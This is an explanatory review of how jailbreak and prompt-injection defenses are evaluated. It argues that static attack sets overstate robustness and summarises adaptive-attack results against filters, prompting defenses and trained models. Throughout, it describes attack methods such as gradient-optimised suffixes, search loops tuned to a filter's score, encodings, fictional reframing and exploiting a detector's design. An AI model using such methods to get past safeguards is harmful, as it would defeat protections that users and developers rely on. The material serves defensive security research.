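# Why static attack sets overstate jailbreak defenses, and how to test against attackers who adapt

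## Jailbreaks, defenses and the tests that score them

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to do something its developer meant it to refuse. Most of these models are large language models, which generate text and increasingly operate other software. Developers train them to refuse certain requests, such as help with fraud or weapons, and often add further safeguards. Researchers test these defenses by attacking them and counting how often the attacks succeed. Many tests use attacks assembled beforehand, but a real attacker can study the defense and try something else, so these tests can make a defense look much stronger than it is. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defenses with methods fitted to each. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, though the original papers had reported attack success rates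 near zero for the majority.

Prompt injection is a related attack in which somebody other than the user plants text in material the model will read, such as an email or a web page, to divert the model from the user's task. This is possible because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. The US standards institute NIST (2025) likens the flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old way of inserting database commands through a web form. The user, who is the attacker in a jailbreak, is often the victim of a prompt injection and may lose private data or money. Some authors call an attack by the user "direct" prompt injection, but here "prompt injection" alone always means text planted by a third party.

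Results on jailbreaks and prompt injections both help show how well defenses work against attackers who adapt, because in both cases an attacker can keep rewriting a piece of text until a model or a filter mishandles it. Nasr and colleagues broke defenses against both with the same families of search method, and found that research on both commonly tests defenses on stored attacks. Success rates for the two attacks are hard to combine, because a successful jailbreak produces a harmful answer, while a successful prompt injection usually triggers an action such as a bank transfer.

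### The main kinds of defense

Safety training changes the model's parameters so that it declines harmful requests, typically using example answers and rewards for answers that human raters prefer. Defensive prompts add text around the input without changing the model. One version repeats the user's request after any untrusted material, and another puts markers around that material and tells the model to ignore instructions between them. Training on known attacks adds past jailbreaks or injections to the training data, in the hope that the model will also resist new ones.

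Input and output filters are separate classifiers that check what goes into or comes out of the model and block what looks harmful. Monitors of internal activity run small classifiers, called probes, on the numbers the model computes while processing a request. Developers can combine these methods. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system with probes, a classifier that evaluates each output in the context of the conversation, and a check that needs more compute and runs only on flagged content. The system is meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single techniques that work across most harmful requests in a domain.

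All of these defenses can also fail by blocking harmless requests. A system that refused everything would get a perfect security score, so a useful test also measures how the defense affects ordinary work.

### One test run, step by step

A test starts from a harmful goal, such as a phishing email that tricks people into giving up their passwords. A well-trained model would normally refuse the plain request. The attack changes the request, perhaps by wrapping it in a story, encoding it or adding a string of odd characters. The model, with its defense in place, responds. A judge, which may be a person but is more often another model, decides whether the response fulfils the goal. The judge compares the response with the original goal rather than the attack text because, as Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*, the attack may have disguised the request too heavily for a comparison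 to work.

The tester repeats this over many goals and reports the attack success rate, or ASR. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, write it for a single goal *y* as

ASR = (1/N) Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

where x₁ to x_N are the attack texts, f(xᵢ) is the model's response to the i-th of them, and c is the judge's verdict, 1 for success and 0 for failure.

This formula gives the share of attempts that succeed, but according to *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), published ASRs really reflect the share of goals met, and studies differ in how many tries they allow per goal. If a single try succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *K* independent tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. With p at 1% and K at 392, that chance is 98%. The figure of 392 comes from a real comparison, in which a new attack scored 0.89 with the best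 of 392 responses and its rival scored 0.31 with one response each. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to the model Llama 2 7B Chat. With 50 tries each at a very random sampling setting, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. An earlier study had reported 31% for one try, with a somewhat different judge. An ASR is therefore hard to interpret unless the study states whether it counts attempts or goals and how many tries it allowed per goal.

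The judge introduces errors of its own. Suppose the true success rate is α, and the judge correctly recognises a share TPR of real successes and wrongly counts a share FPR of failures as successes. The expected score is then

TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attackers break two systems at the same actual rate, half the time, and a judge is 80% accurate on both. Because the judge makes a different mix of errors on each, one system scores 0.46 and the other 0.60. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) compared six real judges with the majority vote of three experts on 300 examples. A judge that only searched for certain phrases agreed with the experts 56.0% of the time, while the best, a Llama 3 model with a custom prompt, agreed 90.7% of the time. Small differences between published ASRs may therefore come from the judge alone.

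### What the benchmarks hold fixed

A test can use a fixed list of goals, so that two laboratories can compare results, and still let the attacker try any wording. Such lists have their own faults. In one set of 160 "harmful" requests, Chouldechova and colleagues found an innocuous question about adult dating apps. A static attack set is a collection of attacks fixed before the defense is tested and not changed in response to it. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker changes to suit the defense, using knowledge of it or its responses. The static-adaptive gap is a defense's ASR under adaptive attack minus its ASR on a static attack set.

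Three benchmarks from 2024 recur throughout this literature, and they fix different parts of the test. Mazeika and colleagues released HarmBench in February 2024, having found at least nine evaluation setups in earlier work. It fixes 510 harmful goals, 100 for development and 410 for testing. It also fixes the judge, the method for choosing each word of the response, and the response's length, because its developers found that length alone could move the ASR by up to 30% under older judges. It does not fix the attack texts. Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defenses, and many of the methods produced new text for each target.

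HarmBench fixes the set of attack methods, which also matters. The same team trained a model against GCG, a method that uses the target's gradients (the direction in which each small change moves the output) to find a suffix that makes the model comply. GCG then succeeded in 5.9% of cases, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat. The improvement was smaller against methods unlike GCG. The team later released its attack strings too, so anyone can replay them as a static set.

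JailbreakBench followed in April 2024 with 100 harmful goals and 100 harmless ones on matching topics. Its central component is a public archive of attack strings. To score defenses, Chao and colleagues took the strings that had worked on the undefended model and replayed them with the defense switched on. One defense was a perplexity filter, which rejects text that a language model finds improbable. On the model Vicuna, it cut the success rate of GCG's garbled suffixes from 80% to 3%, but only cut the rate from 89% to 88% for an attack that combines a hand-written template with random search. The filter's measured effectiveness therefore depended heavily on which strings were in the archive. Chao and colleagues acknowledged that replay gives only a lower bound on what the strongest attacker could achieve, and they designed the benchmark to accept adaptive attacks from others.

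*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, June 2024) tests prompt injection on agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a bank account. It pairs 97 user tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 security cases. Ordinary code checks whether money moved or an email went out. Using a model as the judge would be risky, because a good injection might hijack it too.

AgentDojo has fixed tasks and checks, but its attacks are meant to change. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that a static benchmark would be of limited use, and they let researchers add new attacks. But the attacks they supplied were generic, so a researcher who runs the benchmark unchanged is performing a static test. Even the attack they labelled adaptive picked the best of four ready-made prompts for each case, which is closer to a well-chosen replay. The benchmark is still in use. *Assessing Automated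 Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts over 900 pairings of task and attack in it, and *StepGuard* (2026) runs it alongside AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with longer tasks in which some third-party instructions are helpful, so a defense cannot do well on AgentDyn simply by ignoring all outside content.

New standard attack suites are also still appearing. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* presents a draft benchmark from an industry consortium, in which a standardized set of jailbreaks lowered the average safety score of 39 text models by 19.81 percentage points. The consortium calls this drop from no attack to a standard attack the "Resilience Gap". The static-adaptive gap is the further drop when attackers adapt.

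### Four levels of attacker

The weakest attacker in these tests replays stored attacks regardless of how the defense responds, which requires almost no resources.

A generic search method takes more computation. GCG, for instance, runs 500 steps with 512 queries each to find a suffix of about 20 tokens (the word fragments that models process). Other methods have a second language model rewrite the request repeatedly. If the search runs on the defended system, the text does respond to the defense in a limited way, but the method still optimizes an objective written for a different target. This case falls between static and adaptive, and Nasr and colleagues consider it inadequate, particularly when the attack budget (the queries, computation, money or expert hours the attacker may use) is small.

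The attacker tunes a search to the defense by changing the method itself. Nasr and colleagues describe a loop in which the attacker proposes candidate texts, scores them, selects the best and updates the search. They fed the filter's confidence score back into the loop when attacking filters, which steered the search towards text that would get past both the filter and the model.

A skilled human can abandon one line of attack and invent another. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants, who collectively succeeded more often than the automated search on the scenarios where the two were compared. But human testing is expensive, and people differ widely in skill. At all four levels, the usual test keeps the defense fixed while the attacks change.

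How much an attacker can do also depends on their access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, as GCG requires. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and see the output, which may include probabilities for each possible word or only the finished text. NIST calls the cases in between "gray-box". An attacker without white-box access can still search for an attack on an open model and then use it on the target, though it works less often there. The GCG suffixes that Chao and colleagues found on Vicuna worked for 80% of goals on Vicuna and 4% on GPT-4.

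Knowing how a defense works is different from having access to the model. An attacker may have read the paper that describes a filter but have no copy of the filter itself. Security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows the design, because a defense that depends on secrecy fails once the secret is out. Smaller details can also matter. In AgentDojo, an injection that addressed the user and the model by their correct names succeeded in 47.7% of cases, compared with 45.8% when it used no names and about 23% when it used a wrong name.

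A bare ASR includes none of this information. Xu and colleagues compared 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys on jailbreaks and reported that 20 of them evaluated attacks by ASR alone. Their own comparison table appears to show 18, which is still nearly two thirds. Only seven of the 28 recorded how much computation or time an attack took. A study that reports only ASR could still have used a strong adaptive attacker, but a reader who has only the percentage cannot tell whether a score of 2% came from experts attacking the defense for a month or from someone replaying last year's prompts.

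## How a fixed attack set makes a defense look stronger than it is

The static score of a defense is the average success of attacks in a stored set. If the set pairs attacks x₁ to x_n with goals y₁ to y_n, and f is the model with its defense switched on, then

static ASR = (1/n) Σ c(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where c is again the judge's verdict (1 or 0). The adaptive score takes each of m goals and asks whether the best attack that an attacker can find within a budget B succeeds:

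adaptive ASR(B) = (1/m) Σ max c(f(x), yⱼ)

The maximum is over every text x that the attacker can find and try against goal yⱼ within the budget, so it equals 1 if any of them succeeds. It is inside the sum because the attacker can use a different attack for each goal.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends scoring each item by its best attack. It deals with image classifiers, which an attacker can fool by changing a picture slightly. It also explains that a few hundred random samples are enough to estimate an average, but nobody can try every possible input, so testers have to search for the best attack and may miss it. A measured adaptive ASR is therefore a lower bound on what a better search would achieve. If it is below the static ASR on the same goals, the search has failed, because the attacker could at least have replayed the stored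 attacks.

A larger stored set makes the static ASR more precise but no closer to the adaptive ASR, because the two estimate different quantities. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this mismatch to a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another.

The two scores also need to cover the same goals. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran stored attacks on 420 cases but adaptive attacks, which take more resources, on only 40 cases picked as vulnerable. Some of the difference between the two results could come from the choice of cases.

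### Four causes of the gap

Developers often train a defense on attacks that are already public, or patch it when an attack becomes known. The stored attacks then stop working, while new attacks of the same kind still succeed. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that stored templates that encode, split or wrap a request worked poorly, apparently because safety training had largely fixed those well-documented vulnerabilities. The attacks that still worked changed how the request was framed.

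The wording of the goals can also make a defense look stronger than it is. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) noticed that the requests in HarmBench and in AdvBench, an older list of 520 harmful requests, are full of words that openly signal harm. They rewrote the requests without those words while keeping the intent. Across ten models, the mean ASR on AdvBench rose from 3.86% to 87.54%, while the HarmBench figure went up from 10.55% to 79.10%. Golchin and Wetter conclude that the models were mostly reacting to the overt wording. But their rewriting also moved requests into fictional settings, a familiar jailbreak technique, so the increase combines the effect of removing the overt wording with that of a new attack.

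A stored set may also omit whole families of attack, such as ciphers, role-play or machine-optimized suffixes. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested seven safeguards around Vicuna, including a guard model, a language model that filters inputs and outputs. The guard cut the ASR from 74% to 3% against a search that recombined ready-made sentences. But the ASR was 19% against an attack in which another language model rewrote its own prompts, even with only a thirtieth of the search budget, so testing with the sentence search alone would have made the guard look stronger than it was.

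Generating more attacks does not necessarily fill the gaps in an attack set. He et al. trained a model to write new prompt injections and added the successful ones to a defense's training data. Most of these relied on two templates. The defense improved against the attacks in its training data, but the attack success rate for a family left out of training rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. Carlini et al. had similarly warned that testing with several nearly identical attacks adds little, and that using the same attack for training and testing is likely to overestimate robustness.

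Even a set that includes every attack family can mislead, because a benchmark averages over the families, while an attacker can pick the one that works best. *AlcaTRAz* (2026) compared attack families on undefended models and found median harm scores ranging from 4 or below for the weakest to 10 for the strongest. An overall ASR therefore depends on the mix of attacks as well as on the defense. Doubling a set by adding attacks that never work would halve the ASR without any change to the defense.

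*Blind, Not Weak* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an average success rate can hide, using eleven ways of encoding harmful requests on two models that accept both images and text. With the best single guard in place, the average encoding succeeded on 17% of goals for one model and 20% for the other. But different encodings worked for different goals, so at least one of the eleven succeeded on 66% of goals for the first model and 82% for the second. Reporting only the strongest attack would not fully solve this problem, because weaker variants may succeed on goals where the strongest one fails (*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, 2026). However, an attacker who does not know which encoding will work may need all eleven tries, so the 66% and 82% figures include some benefit from retrying.

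A replay test usually gives each stored attack one attempt, but a real attacker can retry, which matters in its own right. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, let a small language model make up to ten attempts per goal against two other models, each with and without defenses. In all eight combinations, the first attempt's success rate was within 7 percentage points of the static ASR. The rest of the increase over the static ASR came from later attempts.

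Bayoumi and colleagues then checked whether the attacker was learning from the model's replies. For 100 goals tested on Qwen2.5-7B, they hid the replies and told the attacker only that each attempt had failed. When the model had no defense, the attacker succeeded on 70 goals with the replies hidden and 72 with them visible. Against the strongest defense, it succeeded on 41 and 48, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant. In this experiment, most of the advantage came from having more attempts, though a more capable attacker might benefit more from the replies.

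### An invented example

Suppose a set contains 50 attacks from each of four families, and a defense stops 98% of them. New attacks from those families succeed 10% of the time, and attacks from a fifth family, which is missing from the set, succeed 60% of the time.

| What the attacker does | Calculation | ASR | Cause of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replays the stored attacks | 4 of 200 | 2% | |
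| Writes fresh attacks in the same four families | given | 10% | The defense had learned the stored attacks |
| Uses all five families equally | (4 × 10% + 60%) / 5 | 20% | The set omitted a family |
| Uses only the fifth family | given | 60% | The attacker chooses the best family instead of averaging |
| Makes three independent tries in the fifth family | 1 − 0.4³ | about 94% | The attacker may try again |

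The gap between the static and adaptive results is about 92 percentage points, which sampling error does not explain. With 4 successes in 200 static attacks, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1% to 5%, which excludes even the 10% success rate of fresh attacks from the same families. The interval accounts for chance in drawing the attacks, but not for the defense having been trained on them or for attack families missing from the set.

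How much each step adds depends on the steps before it. Three tries in one of the original families would raise the attack success rate from 10% to 27%, a gain of 17 points, compared with a gain of 34 points from three tries in the fifth family. Choosing a family would gain nothing without the fifth, because the other four are equally strong.

The attacker also does not need to know in advance which family the defense handles worst. If the attacker tries each of the five families once and the tries are independent, the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.9⁴ × 0.4, or about 74%. These calculations treat every goal as equally difficult, and retries add less when some goals are much harder than others.

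### What happens when developers aim at the set

Suppose the developers in the example train the defense on the four attacks that got through. The static ASR falls to zero, but fresh attacks may succeed almost as often as before. The gap between the two rates has widened even though no attacker has improved. This can also happen without training on the attacks. If developers try many versions of a defense and keep the one that scores best on the fixed set, they will sometimes keep a change that helps only on that set.

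The theory of test-set reuse gives a rough estimate of this effect. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) describes a result by Blum and Hardt that, on a test set of N items, a designer who has seen the scores of i − 1 earlier models can inflate the next model's score by an amount on the order of √(i/N). Seeing the scores of four times as many models therefore about doubles the possible inflation, and once i is much larger than N, the score no longer indicates quality.

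By this reasoning, small attack sets stop being useful sooner, and some sets are smaller than they look. Golchin and Wetter found that more than 45% of AdvBench's entries were near-duplicates, and kept only 207 of the 520 for their tests. A single patch may block many near-duplicates. Heavily used sets can also become too easy to be informative. Bayoumi and colleagues set aside AdvBench and JailbreakBench because the models they tested refused nearly all of the prompts even with no added defense. The attack success rates were 0.7% and 2.2%.

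In ordinary machine learning, reusing a test set has done less damage than it could in theory. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models on five image and language tasks and deliberately used test scores to choose settings such as the learning rate. This inflated the scores, but often by less than other sources of noise, such as how the data happened to be split. They also note that when researchers built new test sets for two heavily reused image benchmarks, accuracy fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet, mostly because the new images differed somewhat from the old ones.

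Jailbreak defenses can overfit more than models tuned only by choosing a handful of settings by test score, because developers often train defenses on the attacks themselves. Choosing a few settings gives a model little opportunity to memorize the test. When Fregonara and colleagues trained models directly on the test data, every model scored between 98.9% and 100% on it. Training a defense on public jailbreaks and then testing it on similar ones is closer to training on the test data than to choosing settings.

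Attackers look for whatever a defense's training missed. Nasr and colleagues argue that overfitting to known cases can still bring some benefit in other fields, but that security cannot rely on this. In their experience, when a defense has only a near-zero ASR on public benchmarks to support it, new attacks often break it more easily than most.

### When a static score does not overstate

A mathematical proof can rule out an attack no matter how long the attacker searches. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) describes a system with a proven rule that untrusted text can never authorize an action, alongside an unproven defense against injected instructions. Adaptive attacks lowered the unproven defense's success rate from 94% to 87%, but none authorized an action. Only 12 attempts were aimed at this, which would be weak evidence without the proof.

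A guarantee protects only against the attacks it covers. In the same system, some injections still changed the task or the format of the answer, for instance by turning it into a haiku, because the proof concerned only authority. Carlini and colleagues describe a similar limit for image classifiers. A typical proof shows that no sufficiently small change to certain images will fool the model, but it doesn't cover other images.

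A static score can also be accurate, or even too pessimistic, if the real attackers are weaker than the people who built the set. Someone who copies a prompt from a forum and gives up when it fails is doing roughly what a replay test measures. Nasr and colleagues broke every filter they tested but still consider filters useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks. Copied attacks can also fail against a different model. In experiments by Bayoumi and colleagues, only 7% of the attacks that beat a defended Qwen also worked when replayed once against Llama behind the same defense.

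But assuming that attackers will stay weak is risky. The automated attack in that study took about four minutes per goal on a consumer graphics card. A developer would need evidence about who is attacking the system before assuming that the attackers are weak and relying on a static score.

### Errors in level and errors in ranking

A static test may be badly wrong about how often attacks succeed and still rank two defenses correctly. This would happen if attacks from a stored set succeeded 2% of the time against one defense and 5% against the other, while adaptive attacks succeeded 40% and 60% of the time. The static results would be good enough for choosing between the two defenses, but deciding whether either is safe to deploy requires an accurate success rate.

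Image benchmarks give some reason to trust rankings. Models kept much the same order on the new ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test sets, and also when Fregonara and colleagues tuned every model on the test data. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) therefore argues that ImageNet scores support conclusions about rankings better than conclusions about absolute error rates.

Jailbreak results are likely to be less stable for two reasons. First, every model in those image tests faced the same new pictures, whereas an adaptive attacker looks for each defense's particular weakness and writes different text for each one. Second, the image models had had similar opportunities to overfit. Fregonara and colleagues stress that it is unfair to compare a model tuned on the test set with one that was not, and they cite a deliberately tuned model that climbed into the top ranks of a set of leaderboards. A defense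 trained on a public attack set has the same advantage over one whose developers never used that set.

The evidence from jailbreak tests is mixed. Bayoumi and colleagues found the same order of defenses on Qwen in both tests. On Llama, they compared a reminder to behave safely, placed after the user's message, with markers meant to make the model treat the message as data. The static ASRs were 8.0% for the reminder and 7.0% for the markers, a difference well within chance. With ten attempts, they were 16.3% and 31.3%, an almost twofold difference that did not appear with the stored set.

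Rankings are especially unreliable when every score is close to zero. On the original AdvBench requests, Golchin and Wetter measured an ASR of 0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which tied for the best result, and 2.42% for Claude Sonnet 3.7, which came seventh of ten. The difference was five requests out of 207. After the rewriting, Claude had the lowest ASR, at 79.71%, and Gemini the highest, at 95.65%.

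Averaging across attacks can also change which defense ranks as stronger. Zhang and colleagues doubled the strength of a defense that alters the input before the model answers. The mean ASR across their eleven attacks fell from 23.5% to 22.0%, while the share of goals that at least one attack achieved rose from 81% to 83%. With 100 goals, a difference of two goals is too small to show that the defense got worse, but a developer who looked only at the mean would have recorded an improvement.

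## How large the gap has been when measured

Researchers who worked on image classifiers had this problem years earlier. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting manipulated images. Anish Athalye and colleagues showed in 2018 that some defenses had only obscured the gradients that attackers follow, and Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke more defenses with tailored attacks in 2020. Nasr and colleagues recall that variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defenses published at leading conferences. Meaningful robustness came only from training that computes new attacks at every step, and it extended only to the kinds of attack used in that training. Image researchers had gradient methods that needed little compute and broke defenses more reliably than any person could. Gradient attacks on language models are slower and less reliable, and Nasr and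 colleagues think this is why language model researchers resorted to stored prompts and generic searches with small budgets.

In an early example with a language model, Mazeika and colleagues trained a model against GCG, cutting that attack's success rate to 5.9%. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, presented at ICLR in 2025, reports a 100% success rate against the same model. The attack combined a prompt template, adapted to the target where necessary, with a random search for a suffix. The model was very sensitive to templates containing worked examples. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the second relies on GPT-4 as the judge and HarmBench has its own, but a change of judge is unlikely to explain most of a 94-point difference.

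### Twelve defenses and four ways of attacking them

Nasr and colleagues ran the broadest test, which covered twelve defenses of four types. They released it in October 2025 and presented it at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

Three of the defenses work through prompts. Spotlighting uses markers, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request, and RPO adds text optimized to block known jailbreaks. Three more train the model on attacks, with Circuit Breakers targeting jailbreaks and StruQ and MetaSecAlign targeting prompt injection. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are filters.

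The remaining two defenses rely on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel instructs a detector model to repeat a secret key and ignore the incoming text, then flags the text if the model doesn't repeat the key. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request for a summary in place of the user's task. If the second run makes any of the same tool calls as the first, MELON flags an injection.

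All four attack methods follow the search loop described earlier. The gradient method was GCG, which the team used only on RPO. In the reinforcement learning method, an attacking language model had 32 sessions per case, with five rounds in each to improve a text, and the team also used the scores to update the model's parameters. The search method kept a pool of promising texts for Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite, used another model to grade each attempt from 1 to 10, and could send the target up to 800 queries per case. The fourth method was a contest with $20,000 in prizes. Participants attempted 40 challenges built from AgentDojo tasks and could see the agent's reasoning and tool calls after each attempt. For each defense, the team picked the methods it thought most likely to work.

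The table shows the results of the search on 80 AgentDojo cases. The first figure in each cell is the static ASR, measured with a single ready-made injection template. The second is the adaptive ASR, the share of cases in which the search found a working injection within 800 queries. MetaSecAlign is Llama 3.3 70B with extra training, so the last column shows the results of adding each of the other defenses to it.

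| Added defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Llama 3.3 70B | MetaSecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% | 35% → 100% | 5% → 96% |
| Spotlighting | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% | 28% → 99% | 1% → 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% | 25% → 100% | 4% → 99% |
| Protect AI | 15% → 90% | 0% → 81% | 31% → 94% | 6% → 94% |
| PromptGuard | 26% → 94% | 0% → 75% | 35% → 99% | 4% → 95% |
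| PIGuard | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% | 1% → 61% | 0% → 64% |
| Model Armor | 28% → 90% | 0% → 56% | 33% → 82% | 4% → 82% |
| MELON | 0% → 89% | 0% → 71% | 23% → 95% | 0% → 84% |

The most striking gaps depend heavily on the underlying model. With Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, the attack success rate (ASR) rose from 1% under static attacks to 99% under adaptive ones, but MetaSecAlign's training had already defeated most of the template attacks. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting made little difference even against the template, which succeeded 28% of the time with it and 30% without it. For MetaSecAlign alone, its developers reported a static ASR of 2%, Nasr and colleagues measured 5%, and the search raised it to 96%.

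The top row, with no added defense, also has large gaps, so the table partly measures the weakness of one well-known template. That template never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no added defense, so any defense placed around that model would get a perfect static score. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new injections against each defense, had the same problem with Claude Haiku 4.5, where the static attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time with no defense. Its new injections succeeded at a nontrivial rate against most of the defenses that had stopped the static attack.

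Nasr and colleagues tested the other defenses on different benchmarks. On HarmBench, reinforcement learning attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers, and the gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time against RPO. Reinforcement learning also succeeded in every case tried against StruQ. Against Data Sentinel, the attacker had to make a model perform a different classification task from the one the user assigned. The model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as an undefended model.

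Tests of MELON provide a rare measurement of how much knowing a defense helps an attacker. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded in 76% of cases without any information about MELON, because some injections happened to work only during the user's real task. Once the attacker had the paper and the implementation, it looked for such injections deliberately and succeeded in 95% of cases, an increase of 19 percentage points.

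The contest participants beat every challenge at least once. On 29 scenarios that both they and the automated search attempted, the search succeeded in 69% and the participants collectively in 100%. This comparison favors the participants, because hundreds of them could try each scenario while the search had a single run. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

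The contest is less useful for comparing a defended model with an undefended one. In one scenario on Gemini 2.5 Flash, about 44% of submissions succeeded with Spotlighting and 29% without it. This difference is weak evidence that Spotlighting helped the attackers, because people with different skills may have attempted each version, and many probably resubmitted an attack that already worked to shorten it for extra points.

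### What other groups found

The US government had measured a similar jump several months earlier. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, describes tests of an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model resisted AgentDojo's existing attacks better than its predecessor, and the strongest of them succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed attacks specifically for this model, and the strongest succeeded 81% of the time.

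The red-teamers wrote their attacks using a random subset of the tasks in AgentDojo's simulated office and measured success on other tasks, so the increase did not come simply from fitting each attack to its test case. The attacks also worked in the travel, banking and Slack environments. On five attack goals, repeated attempts raised the average success rate from 57% with one try to 80% with 25.

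Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, tested eight defenses on agents built on two small open models, using 100 cases from the InjecAgent prompt injection benchmark. The attackers had white-box access to both the agent and the defense. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against every defense tested on either agent. On the Vicuna 7B agent, the original attacks succeeded 56% of the time with no defense and only 12% of the time after the model had been trained to resist injections. On the Llama 3 8B agent, the original attacks succeeded only 9% of the time with no defense, so the adaptive attacks did far better against the defended agent than the original attacks did against the undefended one.

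The adaptive attacks in that last comparison differed from the original ones in two ways, because they added machine-optimized strings and tailored them to the defense. Zhan and colleagues separated these changes for two defenses. They first optimized strings against the undefended agent and tried them on the defended one, then optimized new strings to account for the defense.

| Defense | Agent | Strings optimized without the defense | Strings optimized against the defense |
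|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Vicuna 7B | 24% | 76% |
| Perplexity filter | Llama 3 8B | 22% | 61% |
| Paraphrasing of outside text | Vicuna 7B | 53% | 79% |
| Paraphrasing of outside text | Llama 3 8B | 8% | 54% |

The increases of 26 to 52 points come from adapting the attack to the defense. For the perplexity filter, this meant changing the search algorithm as well as its target. The study tested each defense alone and did not measure its effect on ordinary work.

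### Does the attacker learn, or only retry?

Bayoumi and colleagues found that their small attacking model gained most of its advantage from repeated attempts and little from reading the target's replies. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark with much stronger attackers, suggests otherwise. It used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as both attackers and defenders in 21 scenarios, such as trying to extract a password or get a paper accepted with forged reviewer scores. An attacker had up to 15 rounds and could see what had happened in earlier ones, while the defender started each round afresh.

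In the first round, attackers succeeded against Opus and GPT-5.4 in 0% of contests and against Gemini in 1%. After 15 rounds, the success rates were 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%, and still rising. (The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues has slightly higher figures, from 8.3% to 19.0%.) A single-attempt test would have missed nearly all of these successes, though the first round is not quite a static test because the attacker writes a new text for it.

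Jain and colleagues then took away the attacker's memory on three scenarios while still allowing 15 attempts. The attacker won 13 of 36 contests with its history and none without it. This control removed more than Bayoumi and colleagues had, because the attacker could no longer see its earlier attempts and may have kept repeating them. The failure of retrying alone still fits the idea that capable attackers benefit more from feedback.

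In the same study, Jain and colleagues replayed the inputs from 62 successful contests. The inputs worked again in 67% of trials against the same model, but in only 12% against the other two models. A developer who tested a new model with attacks collected from a competitor's model would therefore see a low ASR whether or not the new model was any safer.

### Smaller gaps, and a reversed ranking

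Some later tests found much smaller gaps than Nasr et al. did. In June 2026, He et al. ran six black-box attacks against seven existing defenses. For each defense, they took the success rates of the best static attack and the best adaptive attack, then averaged each across the defenses. On Qwen3-4B, the average was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the adaptive average was 11.5 percentage points higher than the static one.

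The adaptive attacks covered only 40 cases, all picked because the undefended model was vulnerable in them. The undefended model's results can be used to roughly estimate the effect of this selection. With no defense, the worst ASR on Qwen rose from 46.2% under static attacks to 57.5% under adaptive ones, or about 11 points. With PIGuard, it rose from 5.7% to 50.0%, or about 44 points. The choice of cases could explain some of PIGuard's increase, but probably not most of it.

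PIGuard's results also show that a static test can rank the weakest defense first. PIGuard had the lowest average ASR of the seven defenses against static attacks, 3.3% on Qwen and 2.5% on Llama. Against adaptive attacks it had the highest, 33.8% and 18.8%, slightly worse than no defense at all. MetaSecAlign had nearly the same static averages but much lower adaptive ones, 12.5% and 5.0%.

These results are hard to reconcile with those of Nasr and colleagues, who broke MetaSecAlign 96% of the time and found PIGuard the most resistant of the four filters. The underlying models differed in size, and He and colleagues gave their version of the genetic search 200 queries per case instead of 800. An adaptive ASR depends on the attacker as well as the defense, so 12.5% in one study does not contradict 96% in another, but neither figure measures how MetaSecAlign performs against adaptive attackers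 in general.

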